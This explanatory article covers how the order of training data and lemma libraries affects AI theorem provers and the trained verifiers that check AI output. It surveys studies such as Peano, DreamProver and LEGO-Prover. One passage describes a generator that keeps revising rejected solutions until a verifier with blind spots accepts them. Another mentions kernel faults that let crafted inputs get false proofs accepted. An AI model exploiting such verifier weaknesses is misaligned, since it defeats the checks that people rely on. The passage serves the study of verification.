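# Sequencing training data when teaching AI systems to verify other AI systems

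## Provers, verifiers and the kinds of order

AI systems now write mathematical proofs, computer programs and long chains of reasoning faster than people can read them, and developers increasingly use other AI systems to check the results. The *generator* is the system that produces the output, and the *verifier* is a second model trained to judge whether that output is correct or acceptable. The verifier learns from examples, such as solutions that people have marked right or wrong. Sequencing means choosing the order in which it sees them. The question is whether the same examples in a different order would produce a verifier that catches different errors.

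In automated theorem proving, a proof either follows the rules or breaks them, and nearly every theorem rests on earlier ones, so order matters in ways that researchers can measure.

### Formal proofs and proof checkers

A *formal proof* spells out every step of an argument in a language precise enough for a computer to check. Lean is both such a language and a proof assistant, which is software that helps people build formal proofs. A *proof checker* is a fixed program that accepts a formal proof only if every step follows the rules. Lean's proof checker is its kernel, which the Lean language reference describes as a minimal program that only checks proofs. People seldom write the kernel's input by hand and instead call *tactics*, named procedures that each carry out several proof steps at once. A bug in a tactic does little harm because the kernel checks whatever the tactic builds.

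A *lemma* is a proved statement that people keep for use in later proofs. The tutorial for Lean has a small case. Suppose someone wants to prove that m + n = n + m for all natural numbers. Lean defines addition by what happens to the second number: m + 0 is m, and m + (n + 1) is (m + n) + 1. The natural proof is by induction on n, which means proving the claim for 0 and then showing that if it holds for n it also holds for n + 1. The second half gets stuck. The definition gives a rule for adding 1 to the second number but none for adding 1 to the first. The missing fact is a lemma, `succ_add`, and once it is there the proof goes through:

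```lean
theorem succ_add (n m : Nat) : Nat.succ n + m = Nat.succ (n + m) := by
  induction m with
  | zero => rfl
  | succ k ih => rw [Nat.add_succ, Nat.add_succ, ih]

theorem add_comm (m n : Nat) : m + n = n + m := by
  induction n with
  | zero => rw [Nat.add_zero, Nat.zero_add]
  | succ k ih => rw [Nat.add_succ, ih, succ_add]
```

Here `Nat.succ n` means n + 1, `rw` is a tactic that rewrites the goal using the equations in the brackets, and `ih` is the assumption that the claim holds one step earlier. The last line uses `succ_add` by name. Swapping the two theorems in the file makes Lean report an error at that line, because the lemma does not exist yet. *Lecture 4 — Introduction to Lean* explains that the finished proof refers to the lemma by name and does not contain a copy of its proof.

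A prover's *library* is the stock of definitions, lemmas and procedures it can call on. Reusing them can save a lot of work. *The Equational Theories Project* (Bolan, Breitner and colleagues, 2025) worked out which of 4,694 simple algebraic laws imply which others, about 22 million possible implications in all. Of these, 8,178,279 are true, but only 10,657 needed a direct proof. The rest followed by general rules, such as the rule that if A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C.

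A *prover* is a system that searches for proofs of stated theorems. In *Learning to Prove Theorems by Learning to Generate Theorems*, Wang and Deng (2020) describe its task as proving a target theorem, given a set of background theorems that it may use as known facts. The number of possible steps explodes with long proofs and large libraries, so many provers use a neural network to pick promising steps. A prover's *reach* is the set of theorems it can prove within a fixed budget of computation.

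### More output than anyone can check

In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, which it had given roughly 4,000 problems. Kang and Kim (2026), in *Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$*, note that many of the manuscripts came with Lean proofs, but that OpenAI warned that some of those without Lean proofs could have issues. Anthropic's model Claude had already proved that more than two thirds of the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, which is central to the study of prime numbers, lie on a single line. Das and Banerjee (2026), in *Proof Perplexity*, analysed the Lean version of that proof and counted 2,399 declarations (individual definitions and theorems).

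Human referees cannot keep up with this. Bolan and colleagues had already chosen Lean because they had more than twenty million statements, too many for human moderators to review. But a proof checker works only on what someone has translated into its language, and most of what AI systems produce (advice, reports, ordinary prose arguments) has no formal version. People or a trained model must check that material.

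### How a verifier learns

*On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2025) defines precisely what a trained verifier does. The verifier reads a problem and a solution in ordinary language, one step at a time, and answers yes or no to each step. It accepts the solution if every answer is yes. Otherwise, the first no marks where the reasoning went wrong.

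Such a verifier can accept a wrong output (a *false positive*) or reject a correct one (a *false negative*). These errors can have very different consequences, since a false negative wastes good work, while a false positive lets an error through marked as correct.

The simplest guarantee that Balcan and colleagues prove concerns a finite collection *H* of possible verifiers, one of which is perfect. The learner sees solutions drawn at random from some source, each with its first faulty step marked, and may pick any verifier in *H* that makes no mistake on them. With probability at least 1 − δ, the chosen verifier errs on at most a fraction ε of new solutions from the same source, provided that the number of examples is at least

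$$\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\left(\log|H| + \log\frac{1}{\delta}\right).$$

With a million candidate verifiers and both ε and δ at one per cent, that comes to about 1,840 examples. The result does not depend on the order of the examples. But two verifiers can both fit every training example and err on fewer than one new solution in a hundred, yet err on different ones. The theorem does not distinguish between them, but the order of training might affect which one training produces.

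A guarantee against false positives requires more training examples. Balcan and colleagues also study verifiers that, on most problems, must accept no faulty solutions while still accepting most correct ones. If the learner sees only one random correct solution per problem, the number of examples it needs can grow roughly in proportion to the size of *H* rather than its logarithm. For a million candidates, that means about a million examples instead of thousands.

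In practice the verifier is usually a neural network, which is trained rather than picked from a list. Training slightly changes the network's many adjustable numbers, its *weights*, after each small batch of examples. *Supervised fine-tuning* trains an existing model further to imitate given answers, such as expert verdicts. In *reinforcement learning*, the model produces its own answers, and training adjusts it towards those that score well. Wang and Deng describe the same division among provers: some learn by imitating human proofs step by step, while others receive a reward only when they complete a whole proof. Both methods risk *forgetting*, the loss of an earlier skill during later training.

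### Four things that "order" can mean

Papers on this subject use "order" to mean at least four different things, and a finding about one may not hold for another.

*Library order* is the order in which lemmas enter a prover's library. In the example above, `succ_add` has to enter before `add_comm`. Library order matters even for a prover with frozen weights or no neural network, because it can prove more after someone adds the right lemma.

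*Example order* is the order in which training examples update a network's weights. Each update starts from the weights produced by earlier updates, so the same example can have a different effect early in training than it does late. A *curriculum* is a rule for choosing which examples a learner sees at each point in training, and the most familiar one goes from easy to hard. *Order sensitivity* is how much the trained system changes when the same data comes in a different order.

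*Stage order* is the order of whole phases of training. A developer may run supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning, or teach a verifier to find errors before teaching it to give a final verdict. The stages differ in their data and often in their training method, so changing the stages usually changes more than their order. This makes stage order harder to study than a simple reshuffle.

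*Verifier timing* is the timing of a verifier's data relative to the generator's progress. For example, a verifier may have been trained only on an earlier generator's mistakes and now face a generator that makes different ones. Reordering the verifier's examples would not fix this because they are out of date.

A single experiment can mix these up. When a prover learns from its own successes, each new proof may go into the library and also become a training example. If such a prover does better under one order than another, the gain could come from having the right lemma available, from better weights, or from both. Separating these effects requires an experiment that holds either the library or the weights fixed.

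### Some orders are forced and many are free

*The Network Structure of Mathlib* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2026) maps the dependencies in Mathlib, the largest mathematical library for Lean, as it stood on 2 February 2026. The map has 308,129 declarations and about 8.4 million arrows, each pointing from a declaration to another that it uses. Lean's type-checker forbids circular dependencies, so the whole library can always be listed with each declaration after everything it uses. Computer scientists call such a list a *topological order*.

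The library has many possible topological orders. Li and colleagues found that it sorts into only 84 layers, so even the longest chains of dependencies are short compared with the size of the library. Nothing else in the library depends on 119,633 of its declarations, well over a third of the total, so these could all go at the end in any order. That alone allows 119,633! (factorial) different topological orders, a number with more than half a million digits.

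Even the dependency order of a library is only partly forced. A theorem depends on some declarations because its statement mentions them, and on others only because a particular proof uses them. Li and colleagues put 43.9% of dependencies in the second group. A different proof of the same theorem could remove some of these and add others, so the order depends partly on how people chose to prove the theorems.

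Dependency order also doesn't track difficulty or importance. The compiler inserts nearly three quarters of the dependencies automatically, and the most-used declarations are mostly Lean's own infrastructure. `Eq.refl`, the trivial fact that a thing equals itself, is used by 69,580 declarations, while the Chinese Remainder Theorem, a basic result in number theory, is not in the top hundred. A curriculum that follows dependencies puts the infrastructure first, which may or may not be what a learner needs.

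A verifier's training examples have no such map. Showing a model a graded solution about calculus before one about addition doesn't break anything or cause a compiler error. Almost any order is allowed, so the choice depends entirely on how the order affects the model's weights.

### What a bad order can cost

Provers and verifiers differ most in what goes wrong when the order is bad. Kang and Kim state the prover's side as a theorem. The theorem concerns a problem *a*, a possible answer *w*, and an exact check *R*(*a*, *w*) that always returns yes or no. For a prover, *a* is a statement, *w* is a candidate proof, and *R* is the proof checker. The system tries candidates one at a time until one passes or its budget runs out.

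The check is exact, so if a candidate passes, the problem has an answer. The system errs only when it gives up and returns "no" for a problem that has an answer. Kang and Kim prove that if no general procedure can separate the problems that have answers from those that don't, as is the case for provability in general, there are infinitely many such errors, however good the source of candidates. A better source finds more answers within the budget, but it doesn't change *R*.

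The same result applies to a poorly ordered library. The order affects which candidates a prover tries and how soon, so the prover may prove fewer statements, but it will not start proving false ones.

Lean's developers point out that even their strictest procedure relies on the soundness of Lean's logic, on the kernel's code and on a human having stated the right theorem. Lean (2026) fixed three faults in September 2026, all found with OpenAI's internal models, that let a deliberately constructed input get a proof of a false statement accepted. One of the faults involved order, since the kernel's answer to a query could depend on which queries had come before. But a fixed checker can be repaired once for everybody, and anyone can rerun it. *Imaginary quadratic fields of class number at most 2000* (2026) reports such a rerun, in which the kernel started from nothing and rechecked all 123,010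 definitions, theorems and other items on which the main results rest. A second, independently written kernel also checked the proofs.

If a trained neural network replaces *R*, the argument fails at its first step, because acceptance no longer guarantees correctness. If the order of training changes the network's weights, it also changes the check, so a verifier trained in a bad order may accept errors that it would have caught if trained in a better one. Experiments are needed to show how often this happens. Results about library order in provers are poor evidence, since they concern missed proofs and most verifiers have no library to fill. Results about example order seem more likely to carry over, because the networks inside provers and verifiers learn by similar updates, but researchers would still need to measure false positives directly.

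A verifier's mistakes matter more when a generator can try again. Balcan and colleagues warn that their simplest guarantee no longer holds if a generator keeps revising a rejected solution until the verifier accepts it, partly because the revised solutions may no longer resemble the training examples. Suppose a verifier accepts one faulty solution in a hundred, independently each time. After a hundred faulty attempts, the chance that it has accepted at least one is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Real errors are unlikely to be so independent. A verifier may have a *blind spot*, a class of errors that it consistently misses, and a generator that happens to find one can get the same kind of mistake accepted repeatedly.

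## How a library of lemmas changes what a prover can reach

A new lemma makes some proofs shorter, but it also gives the prover one more option to consider at every step of every search. A library helps when the shorter proofs save more search than the extra options add.

### What a lemma saves and what it costs

Suppose a prover can choose among *b* moves at each step, and the shortest proof of some theorem takes *d* steps. There are *b* sequences of one move, *b*² of two moves, and so on. A blind search that tries short sequences first may have to go through *b* + *b*² + … + *b*^*d* of them. When *b* is large, nearly all of these sequences are *d* moves long, so the total is about *b*^*d*.

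Now add a lemma that does the work of *k* consecutive steps in one. The proof shrinks to *d* − *k* + 1 steps, but the prover has *b* + 1 moves to choose from, so the cost becomes about

$$(b+1)^{d-k+1}.$$

More generally, suppose *n* lemmas cut the shortest proof from *d* steps to *d*′. The search gets cheaper only if (*b* + *n*)^*d*′ is less than *b*^*d*, which means

$$n < b^{d/d'} - b.$$

If a prover has 20 moves per step and a theorem's proof takes six steps, blind search tries about 20⁶, or 64 million, sequences. A lemma that replaces three of the steps leaves a four-step proof and 21 moves, so the search tries 21⁴ = 194,481 sequences, about 330 times fewer. Finding the lemma's three-step proof takes only another 20³ = 8,000 sequences.

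Library order matters here because a prover with a budget of one million sequences per theorem can prove the theorem only once the lemma is in the library. If it attempts the theorem first, it will fail, and it will succeed only if it comes back after the lemma is added.

The same lemma can be useless if the library also contains too many unhelpful ones. Suppose the library gains 180 lemmas and only this one helps. The prover now has 200 moves per step, so a four-step search covers 200⁴, or 1.6 billion, sequences, which is 25 times as many as with no lemmas. Adding more than 69 lemmas makes the search larger than it was with none. A lemma that shortens the proof more can offset more unhelpful ones. If the prover could apply this one twice and so cover all six steps, the library could grow to nearly 8,000 lemmas before it did harm.

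Real provers guide their search, and the number of possible moves changes from step to step. A network that ranks the moves well has the same effect as a smaller *b*. Long proofs and large libraries then require less search, though both still add to it.

### Tactics learned from a prover's own solutions

Poesia and Goodman (2022), in *Peano*, measured this trade-off in school algebra. Peano is a theorem-proving language in which the list of valid next steps is always finite, whereas Lean allows infinitely many. They used it to write out five sections of Khan Academy's online algebra course. The first two sections cover evaluating expressions and combining like terms, and the other three cover solving simple equations. Their agent began with basic rules, such as a + b = b + a, and a neural network that learned from the agent's successful searches how to rank steps.

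The agent learned the first two sections, where solutions take up to six steps. It then stalled on the last three, where it solved only trivial equations such as x + 0 = 10. A person can solve x + 1 = 2 in one step, but the basic rules require the agent to subtract 1 from both sides, regroup the left side, evaluate each piece and substitute the results back. Poesia and Goodman estimate that an agent choosing moves at random would find the shortest such solution about once in 10¹² tries. The network learns only from successes, so it had almost no training data for these sections.

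They then let the agent build its own tactics. After each batch of problems, the procedure runs as follows:

1. It takes every solution found so far and cuts out every run of two or more consecutive actions.
2. It compares runs of the same length in pairs. If two runs use the same actions in the same order, it makes a candidate tactic from them. Where their arguments agree, the tactic keeps the argument, and where they differ, it puts a parameter for the agent to fill in later.
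3. It scores each candidate and adds those above a threshold to the agent's list of moves.
4. It rewrites the old solutions with the new tactics wherever they fit, and trains the network on the shortened versions.

Tactics from later rounds can call tactics from earlier ones. One early tactic applies the rule a + 0 = a, then uses the result to simplify a larger expression. Later tactics simplify a whole side of an equation.

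The score of a tactic *t*, given the set *S* of solutions, is

$$u(t) = \frac{m(t,S)\,(|t|-1)}{p(t)}.$$

Here *m*(*t*, *S*) is the number of places in the solutions where the tactic fits, |*t*| is the number of actions in it, and *p*(*t*) is its number of parameters. Replacing |*t*| actions with one saves |*t*| − 1, so the numerator is the total number of actions saved across all solutions. A two-action tactic that fits 40 places and has two parameters scores 40 × 1 / 2 = 20. A four-action tactic that fits 10 places and has three parameters scores 10 × 3 / 3 = 10. Dividing by the number of parameters favours specific tactics, which leave the agent fewer arguments to choose.

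Peano also limits how much tactics enlarge the search by having each tactic return only its last result. An agent that performs four basic steps individually ends up with four new facts, each of which it can use in further moves.

With tactics, the agent eventually solved every problem in all five sections. Poesia and Goodman show one solution to a one-step equation from when the agent had learned 18 tactics. It takes three steps: change both sides, simplify the left, and simplify the right. An agent choosing at random would now find this solution with probability 1.28 × 10⁻⁶, up from about 10⁻¹².

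If the original solution takes nine steps, the old probability implies about 22 choices per step, and the new one about 92. So the tactics roughly quadrupled the choices at each step, but the solution became more than a million times easier to find because it was a third as long.

These probabilities describe an agent with no trained network, so the whole change comes from the library. The learning curves don't separate the library's effect from the network's as cleanly, because each new tactic also changes the solutions that the network trains on.

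### Supplying lemmas to existing provers

A more direct test is to give an existing prover a finished set of lemmas and count what it can now prove. Several such experiments use *condensed detachment*, a small logical system whose only rule is that "x implies y" and "x" together give "y". Before applying the rule, the prover fills in variables only as far as needed to make the two premises match.

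A proof in this system is a tree, with axioms at its leaves and one use of the rule at each branching point. If the same subtree appears twice, the statement it proves can serve as a lemma, and the prover needs to build it only once. *Generating Theorems by Generating Proof Structures* (Wernhard, 2026) gives an example from Metamath, another large library of formal proofs. One theorem's proof has about 2.5 × 10²² steps when written out as a tree, but 3,647 when each repeated part is written only once.

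Rawson, Wernhard and colleagues (2023), in *Lemmas*, tested 312 condensed detachment problems. For each, a prover called SGCD generated many statements that follow from the axioms, and a simple model picked the 200 that looked most useful. The researchers had trained the model on earlier proofs, measuring how many inference steps a candidate lemma saved when they added it and proved the theorem again.

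Four other provers were tested with and without these lemmas, with 30 minutes per problem. The lemmas raised the number of problems leanCoP solved from 77 to 113, and Vampire, one of the strongest general provers, went from 263 to 283. Prover9 gained nine problems. E, another strong prover, dropped from 281 to 275 because it solved five new problems with the lemmas but failed on eleven it had solved without them.

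The difference comes largely from how the provers work. leanCoP searches backwards from the goal and cannot reuse in one branch what it proved in another, so supplied lemmas give it an ability it otherwise lacks. Vampire and E derive new statements from the axioms as they go, so they already produce their own lemmas.

Extra lemmas did little harm at this scale. With 100 seconds per problem, Vampire solved 227 problems without lemmas, 226 with ten, 242 with 25, and 258 with either 100 or 500.

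Rawson and colleagues also solved LCL073-1, which requires proving that a particular axiom implies the transitivity of implication (if a implies b and b implies c, then a implies c). The logician Carew Meredith proved it by hand in the early 1950s. The problem had held the highest difficulty rating in a standard test collection since 1997. Only Larry Wos had found a proof by computer, in 2000, by carrying results and insights from one prover run to the next.

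SGCD found a proof in about four and a half minutes. A first run generated 98,198 lemmas. Fixed rules, with no machine learning, ranked them by features such as size and how much they had in common with the goal. A second run received the top 2,900 and found the proof in 20 seconds. SGCD used these lemmas in place of some of its early search, whereas most provers treat supplied lemmas as additional axioms. The proof has 46 distinct steps, 12 of which were among the supplied lemmas.

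The result was fragile, as only some cut-offs around 3,000 worked, and Rawson and colleagues could not always say why a configuration succeeded or failed. They credit much of the success to the way SGCD built its candidates, by combining each new proof with one of its own parts. This method reaches some long proofs early but misses others completely, so it changes which lemmas appear and when.

Wernhard's later study uses a larger test, 1,374 theorems of propositional logic from Metamath, and a simpler way to choose lemmas. It generates many proofs from the three axioms without a target theorem, then finds the parts that repeat. If a part occurs *r* times and takes *s* steps, storing it once saves (*r* − 1) × *s* steps. The parts that save the most steps become lemmas. This score is close to Peano's, since both multiply the number of uses by the length of what each use replaces.

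The table shows how many of the theorems each prover solved, with an hour for each, when Wernhard supplied lemma sets of different sizes.

| Lemmas supplied | Vampire | E | Prover9 | leanCoP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,023 | 906 | 289 | 90 |
| 100 | 1,290 | 893 | 353 | 527 |
| 200 | 1,250 | 936 | 378 | 505 |
| 1,000 | 1,179 | 999 | 438 | 607 |
| 4,000 | 1,091 | 969 | 387 | 601 |
| 12,000 | 1,064 | 935 | 297 | 609 |

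The best library size depends on the prover. Vampire does best with 100 lemmas and loses most of the gain by 12,000. E and Prover9 peak at 1,000. leanCoP gets most of its improvement from the first 100 and loses little with more, even at 12,000.

The sets also differ in content. With another set of 1,000 lemmas, E solved only 865 theorems, fewer than with none. Some of the gains may be less impressive than they look, because a supplied lemma can be one of the test theorems or a more general version of it. The largest set covers 254 test theorems in this way, which could account for a good part of leanCoP's 609. The set of 100 in the table covers only 62, but Vampire gained 267 theorems from it, so most of that gain must have come from using the lemmas in longer proofs.

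### Mining a large library for missing lemmas

Condensed detachment is a simple setting with few axioms. *Learning-assisted Theorem Proving with Millions of Lemmas* (Kaliszyk and Urban, 2014) tested the same idea on a library people had built for real mathematics. It used HOL Light, a proof assistant like Lean, and Flyspeck, the project that formally proved the Kepler conjecture about the densest way to pack spheres.

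Mathematicians name only a small fraction of what they prove. Flyspeck had 23,323 named theorems, but Kaliszyk and Urban found more than a million distinct intermediate statements in its proofs, even when they counted only those produced by tactics. Earlier work had found that people proved some strong statements repeatedly because nobody had named them, and that other theorems appeared under several names or in needlessly weak versions.

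Kaliszyk and Urban tried several ways to pick out the useful statements. One of their scores is

$$Q(i) = \frac{U(i)\,D(i)}{S(i)},$$

where *U*(*i*) counts how often later proofs use statement *i*, directly or indirectly, *D*(*i*) counts what its own proof depends on, and *S*(*i*) is the number of symbols in it. A statement scores well if it is often needed, hard to derive again and short.

They then tested provers on 1,796 Flyspeck theorems, with 30 seconds per run. The library was far too large to give to a prover whole, so a learned selector first chose the premises that seemed most relevant, usually between 32 and 1,024.

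| Lemmas added to the named theorems | Theorems proved |
|---|---|
| 0 | 517 (28.8%) |
| 1,000 | 501 (27.9%) |
| 5,000 | 502 (28.0%) |
| 10,000 | 601 (33.5%) |
| 20,000 | 638 (35.5%) |
| 60,000 | 661 (36.8%) |
| All, about a million | 378 (21.0%) |

Each row appears to pool several settings of the system, so small differences between rows mean little. But adding every lemma gave the weakest result, well below adding none. Even so, the provers with all the lemmas proved 26 theorems that no others did, more than for any other library size except 60,000. A few theorems needed some of the statements that had been discarded from the smaller libraries.

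The selector limits how many facts reach the prover, however large the library is. But if the library holds many versions of one fact, they can fill the available places and crowd out a different fact that the proof also needs. Kaliszyk and Urban warn of this problem even for the named theorems.

Some of the lemmas that helped were almost trivial. One new proof relied on three of these, including one stating that −1 times −1 is 1. The library already had more general theorems that imply them, but the simple versions either guided the search or combined better with the other premises. Other new proofs used no mined lemmas and were found because the selector had learned from the extra examples to choose better premises. A larger library can therefore help by training the selector as well as by supplying lemmas.

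This study also shows that making a lemma available too early can easily overstate its value. A mined lemma may come from the human proof of the theorem under test, and may be only a step away from that theorem. On HOL Light's core library, the best 14 settings without mined lemmas together proved 63.1% of the theorems. With mined lemmas of every kind, the figure was 76.5%, but it fell to 66.2% when Kaliszyk and Urban excluded lemmas that first appeared in the target theorem's own proof. Most of the apparent gain had come from lemmas that nobody would have had when first trying to prove the theorem.

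Even the 66.2% benefits from some hindsight, because the scores counted each lemma's uses in later parts of the library. In a smaller test on every tenth theorem, Kaliszyk and Urban scored lemmas using only earlier proofs, and the success rate rose modestly, from 61.7% to 64.8%.

### Whether language models reuse what they store

A language model can write its own lemmas in any form, which might make a growing library much more powerful. *LEGO-Prover* (2023) describes a system that uses ChatGPT to write proofs for the proof assistant Isabelle. The model splits a problem into smaller claims, looks up a few related lemmas in the library and writes a proof that may use them. Isabelle checks the proof, and any lemma that passes goes into the library. A second process keeps rewriting stored lemmas into more general forms and tries to prove claims that the first process sends it.

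The test was miniF2F, a set of 488 competition problems in two halves of 244. The system made 100 attempts at each problem, working in rounds so that lemmas from one round could help in the next. It solved 57.0% of the first half and 50.0% of the second, compared with previous bests of 48.0% and 45.5%. By the end, the library held more than 20,000 lemmas. In a comparison on 244 problems, the system solved 50.4% with the growing library and 47.1% without it, a difference of eight problems.

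Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si examined the system again in 2024 and in *LLM Library Learning Fails* (2025). They found no successful proof that reused a stored lemma word for word. Each attempt with the library took 6 to 14 times as much computation as an attempt without it, and the library gave no advantage when computation was equal.

The second finding is more damaging. A model might imitate a lemma it has looked up without copying it, and a search for exact copies would miss this, but a comparison at equal compute would still show any benefit. The compute has to be equal because provers solve more problems when they make more attempts. If a model has a 1 in 500 chance of proving a theorem on each independent attempt, it has an 18% chance of proving it within 100 attempts and a 70% chance within 600. A method that uses six times as much compute per attempt therefore has to have more than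 a 70% chance of success within 100 attempts to show a benefit.

The same applies to claims about curricula. If one training order also includes more training, a better result may come from the extra training rather than the order.

### DreamProver's smaller library

*DreamProver* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) takes up this criticism directly, and Si co-authored both works. The system keeps a small library and devotes most of its effort to deciding what belongs there. Starting with an empty library, it runs five rounds of two stages, called wake and sleep, on a training set of up to 100 problems from one area of mathematics.

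In the wake stage, a language model tries to prove each training problem with the current library. If it fails, it writes a proof outline with gaps, turns each gap into a separate theorem and tries to prove those. In the sleep stage, the system groups its collected theorems by meaning and asks the model for general lemmas that would help prove each group. The system keeps a lemma only if the model can prove it, its structure resembles that of a theorem in the group, and it does not duplicate an existing lemma. When the library is full, the system removes the least-used lemmas.

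The resulting libraries have fewer than 100 lemmas each, so a whole library fits in the model's prompt without a selector. Many of the lemmas are famous results, such as Schur's inequality and Fermat's little theorem. A modern language model has probably seen most of these, so the library may help by supplying precise formal statements with finished proofs, ready for use.

With GPT-5.3-Codex as the language model, the system proved 104 of 154 inequality problems that it had not trained on. Zhang and colleagues then removed parts of the method:

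| Version | Inequality problems proved |
|---|---|
| Full system | 104 |
| One pass instead of repeated cycles | 76 |
| One pass and no grouping by meaning | 53 |
| No library | 55 |
| One pass, with lookup in the style of LEGO-Prover | 61 |

So a library that had grown too large did slightly worse than no library, much as in the older experiments, and a large library with lookup solved only six more problems. Nearly all the benefit came from the repeated cycles and the grouping.

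The system also reused most of its inequality lemmas, with 35 of the 41 appearing in proofs of the test problems. Across inequalities, number theory and combinatorics, 118 of the system's 167 proofs used at least one lemma from the library. The gains were largest where Lean's standard library is of little help. Of 29 hard geometry problems, the system solved 14 with the learned library, while GPT-5.3-Codex alone solved one, even with the relevant axioms and theorems in its prompt.

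The evidence on efficiency is less complete. Zhang and colleagues compare their system with Hilbert, which also splits theorems into smaller parts but keeps no lemmas between problems. They report that DreamProver proves more while producing 42%, 50% and 53% fewer tokens (the pieces of text that a language model generates) in the three areas. Another breakdown in the paper implies smaller reductions of about 30%, 42% and 45%.

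Neither set of figures includes the tokens used to build the library. If we assume 100 training problems per area and divide the tokens used on them among the test problems, the breakdown's figures imply that DreamProver uses about 96% as many tokens as Hilbert for inequalities, 95% for number theory and 143% for combinatorics, where the training tokens are divided among only 43 test problems. DreamProver still proves more theorems in all three areas. The training happens only once, so it would add fewer tokens per problem if people used the library for thousands of problems.

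Zhang and colleagues do not report the comparison that Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si asked for, between a library and plain repeated attempts with equal compute. GPT-5.3-Codex alone solved 56 of the inequality problems in 32 attempts each, using roughly half as many tokens as DreamProver did on the test problems. Doubling its attempts would probably not raise its total to DreamProver's 104, but nobody has published the result. The paper also gives no token counts for the versions of DreamProver with parts removed, so the version without a library may have used more or fewer tokens to solve 55 problems than the full system used to solve 104.

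Other systems keep lemmas only while they work on a single problem. Seed-Prover, one such system described by Zhang and colleagues, collects the conjectures it has proved and chooses among them by difficulty and relevance. Starting a new pool of lemmas for each problem avoids the clutter of a permanent library, but the order of the problems then cannot affect what the pool contains.

### Which experiments changed the order

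Nearly all of these experiments changed what was in the library but not the order of the theorems or problems. Rawson and colleagues, Wernhard, and Zhang and colleagues compared provers with different sets of lemmas. Kaliszyk and Urban kept the theorems in the order in which Flyspeck loads them. *LEGO-Prover* compared a growing library with none. Poesia and Goodman's main experiment gave the agent problems in random order, with and without tactics. Only their follow-up varied the order, by training a second agent on reordered problems.

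The results on content give indirect evidence about order, because the order of a prover's earlier work determines which lemmas it has at any moment. If the prover keeps every lemma and eventually returns to every problem it failed, a bad order should mostly cause delay, as long as the library does not grow so large that it hinders the prover.

By contrast, if a system chooses what to keep, training it on the same problems in a different order might change its final library and which problems it can solve. Peano's agent scores tactics on the solutions it has found so far, and DreamProver discards lemmas that haven't been used much recently. In either system, an early run of unusual problems could push out something needed for later problems, or fill the library with tactics that rarely help. None of these studies measured how often this happens.

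## Ordering theorems by dependency and difficulty

People who train a prover on theorems with known proofs can order them in two main ways. A *dependency order* puts each theorem after the ones its proof uses. A *difficulty order* gives each theorem a score, most often the number of steps in its proof, and puts low scores first. Both orders start with the basics, but they can give very different sequences.

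### Two rankings of one small library

Here is an invented library of six theorems, with plausible step counts.

| | Theorem | Its proof uses | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 + n = n | nothing | 4 |
| B | (n + 1) + m = (n + m) + 1 | nothing | 5 |
| C | m + n = n + m | A and B | 6 |
| D | 7 + n = n + 7 | C | 1 |
| E | No square below 100 ends in 7 | nothing | 11 |
| F | 47 is not a square | E | 2 |

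The order A, B, C, D, E, F respects every dependency, and so do 29 others. Sorting by number of steps gives D, F, A, B, C, E. This order puts D, a special case of C, four places before C, and puts F four places before E, the theorem it relies on.

The *Kendall tau distance* between two orders is the number of pairs they place in opposite order. Six theorems make 15 pairs, and the two orders above differ on seven. Two random orders would differ on 7.5 on average, so sorting by steps matches this dependency order about as well as shuffling would.

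The disagreement arises because a proof's length depends on what is already in the library. D takes one step only because C is there. If we also count the steps in the proofs of the lemmas, D takes 1 + 6 + 4 + 5 = 16 steps, C takes 15 and F takes 13. Sorting by this full length gives A, B, E, F, C, D. Sorting this way always respects the dependencies, because a theorem's full length includes the lengths of everything it uses. But full length is a poor measure of how hard a theorem is for a prover that already has the lemmas. It can also be enormous, as with the Metamath proof in Wernhard's study.

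The better ranking therefore depends on whether the prover has the whole library from the start. If it does, D is an easy exercise and can come first. If it must build its own library, C should come before D.

### Peano's second generation

Poesia and Goodman derived a dependency order from the solutions of their first Peano agent, which had practised school algebra problems in random order and built tactics from those solutions. For each solution, they listed the tactics it used and every earlier tactic that those tactics called. They put problem *a* before problem *b* if *b*'s list contained everything on *a*'s list and at least one more tactic. If neither list contained the other, the two problems could go in either order.

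They compared the result with the order of the five Khan Academy sections that the problems came from. They labelled each problem with its section number and counted the pairs in which a higher number came before a lower one. The sequence 1, 2, 1, 3, for example, has one such pair. Across 100 sampled orders, the tactic-based orders were significantly closer to Khan Academy's than random orders were. They also differed from it in sensible ways. For example, the equation x + 0 = 2 belongs to Khan Academy's third section, but it could come at the start because the agent could solve it directly from the basic rules.

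Poesia and Goodman then used one of these orders to train a second agent, which had to learn its own tactics. They split the sequence into three blocks and at first drew problems only from the first. When the agent solved 90% of its training problems, they added the second block, and when it reached 90% again, they added the third.

The second agent learned faster, and it learned to solve two-step equations, the last section, much earlier than the first agent. Both agents eventually learned to solve every kind of problem in the five sections, so the order changed the speed of learning but not the final result. With a smaller training budget, the slower agent could have learned to solve fewer kinds of problems. Poesia and Goodman make a similar argument about learners with limited lifetimes.

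The second agent got both a new order and a gradual introduction to the problems, so the experiment did not separate their effects. Training another agent on three random blocks with the same 90% gates would have measured the effect of order alone. The agent drew problems at random from the pool, so the detailed ranking mattered only in determining each problem's block. Poesia and Goodman also did not train an agent on Khan Academy's own order or on problems sorted by solution length.

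The curriculum also required the first agent's entire training run, which isn't included in the second agent's learning curve. The extra training makes more sense if many later agents can use the same curriculum.

### LeanAgent's curriculum of repositories

*LeanAgent* (Kumarappan, Tiwari and colleagues, 2024) trains a prover on 23 Lean repositories, one at a time, in an order based on difficulty. The repositories are mathematics projects that people share on GitHub, and many contain theorems marked `sorry`, Lean's placeholder for a missing proof. The prover tries to fill in these missing proofs.

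LeanAgent builds on an earlier prover, ReProver, which has two neural networks. The *retriever* picks out library facts that might help with the current goal, and the *tactic generator* proposes the next step. LeanAgent trains only the retriever, making one pass through each repository's data.

The score for a theorem whose proof has *S* steps is *e*^*S*. Kumarappan and colleagues chose an exponential because the number of possible proofs grows very quickly as proofs get longer. But *e*^*S* rises with *S*, so both rank theorems in the same order. The system uses the score only to divide theorems into easy, medium and hard groups, at the 33rd and 67th percentiles, so *S* alone would have produced the same curriculum.

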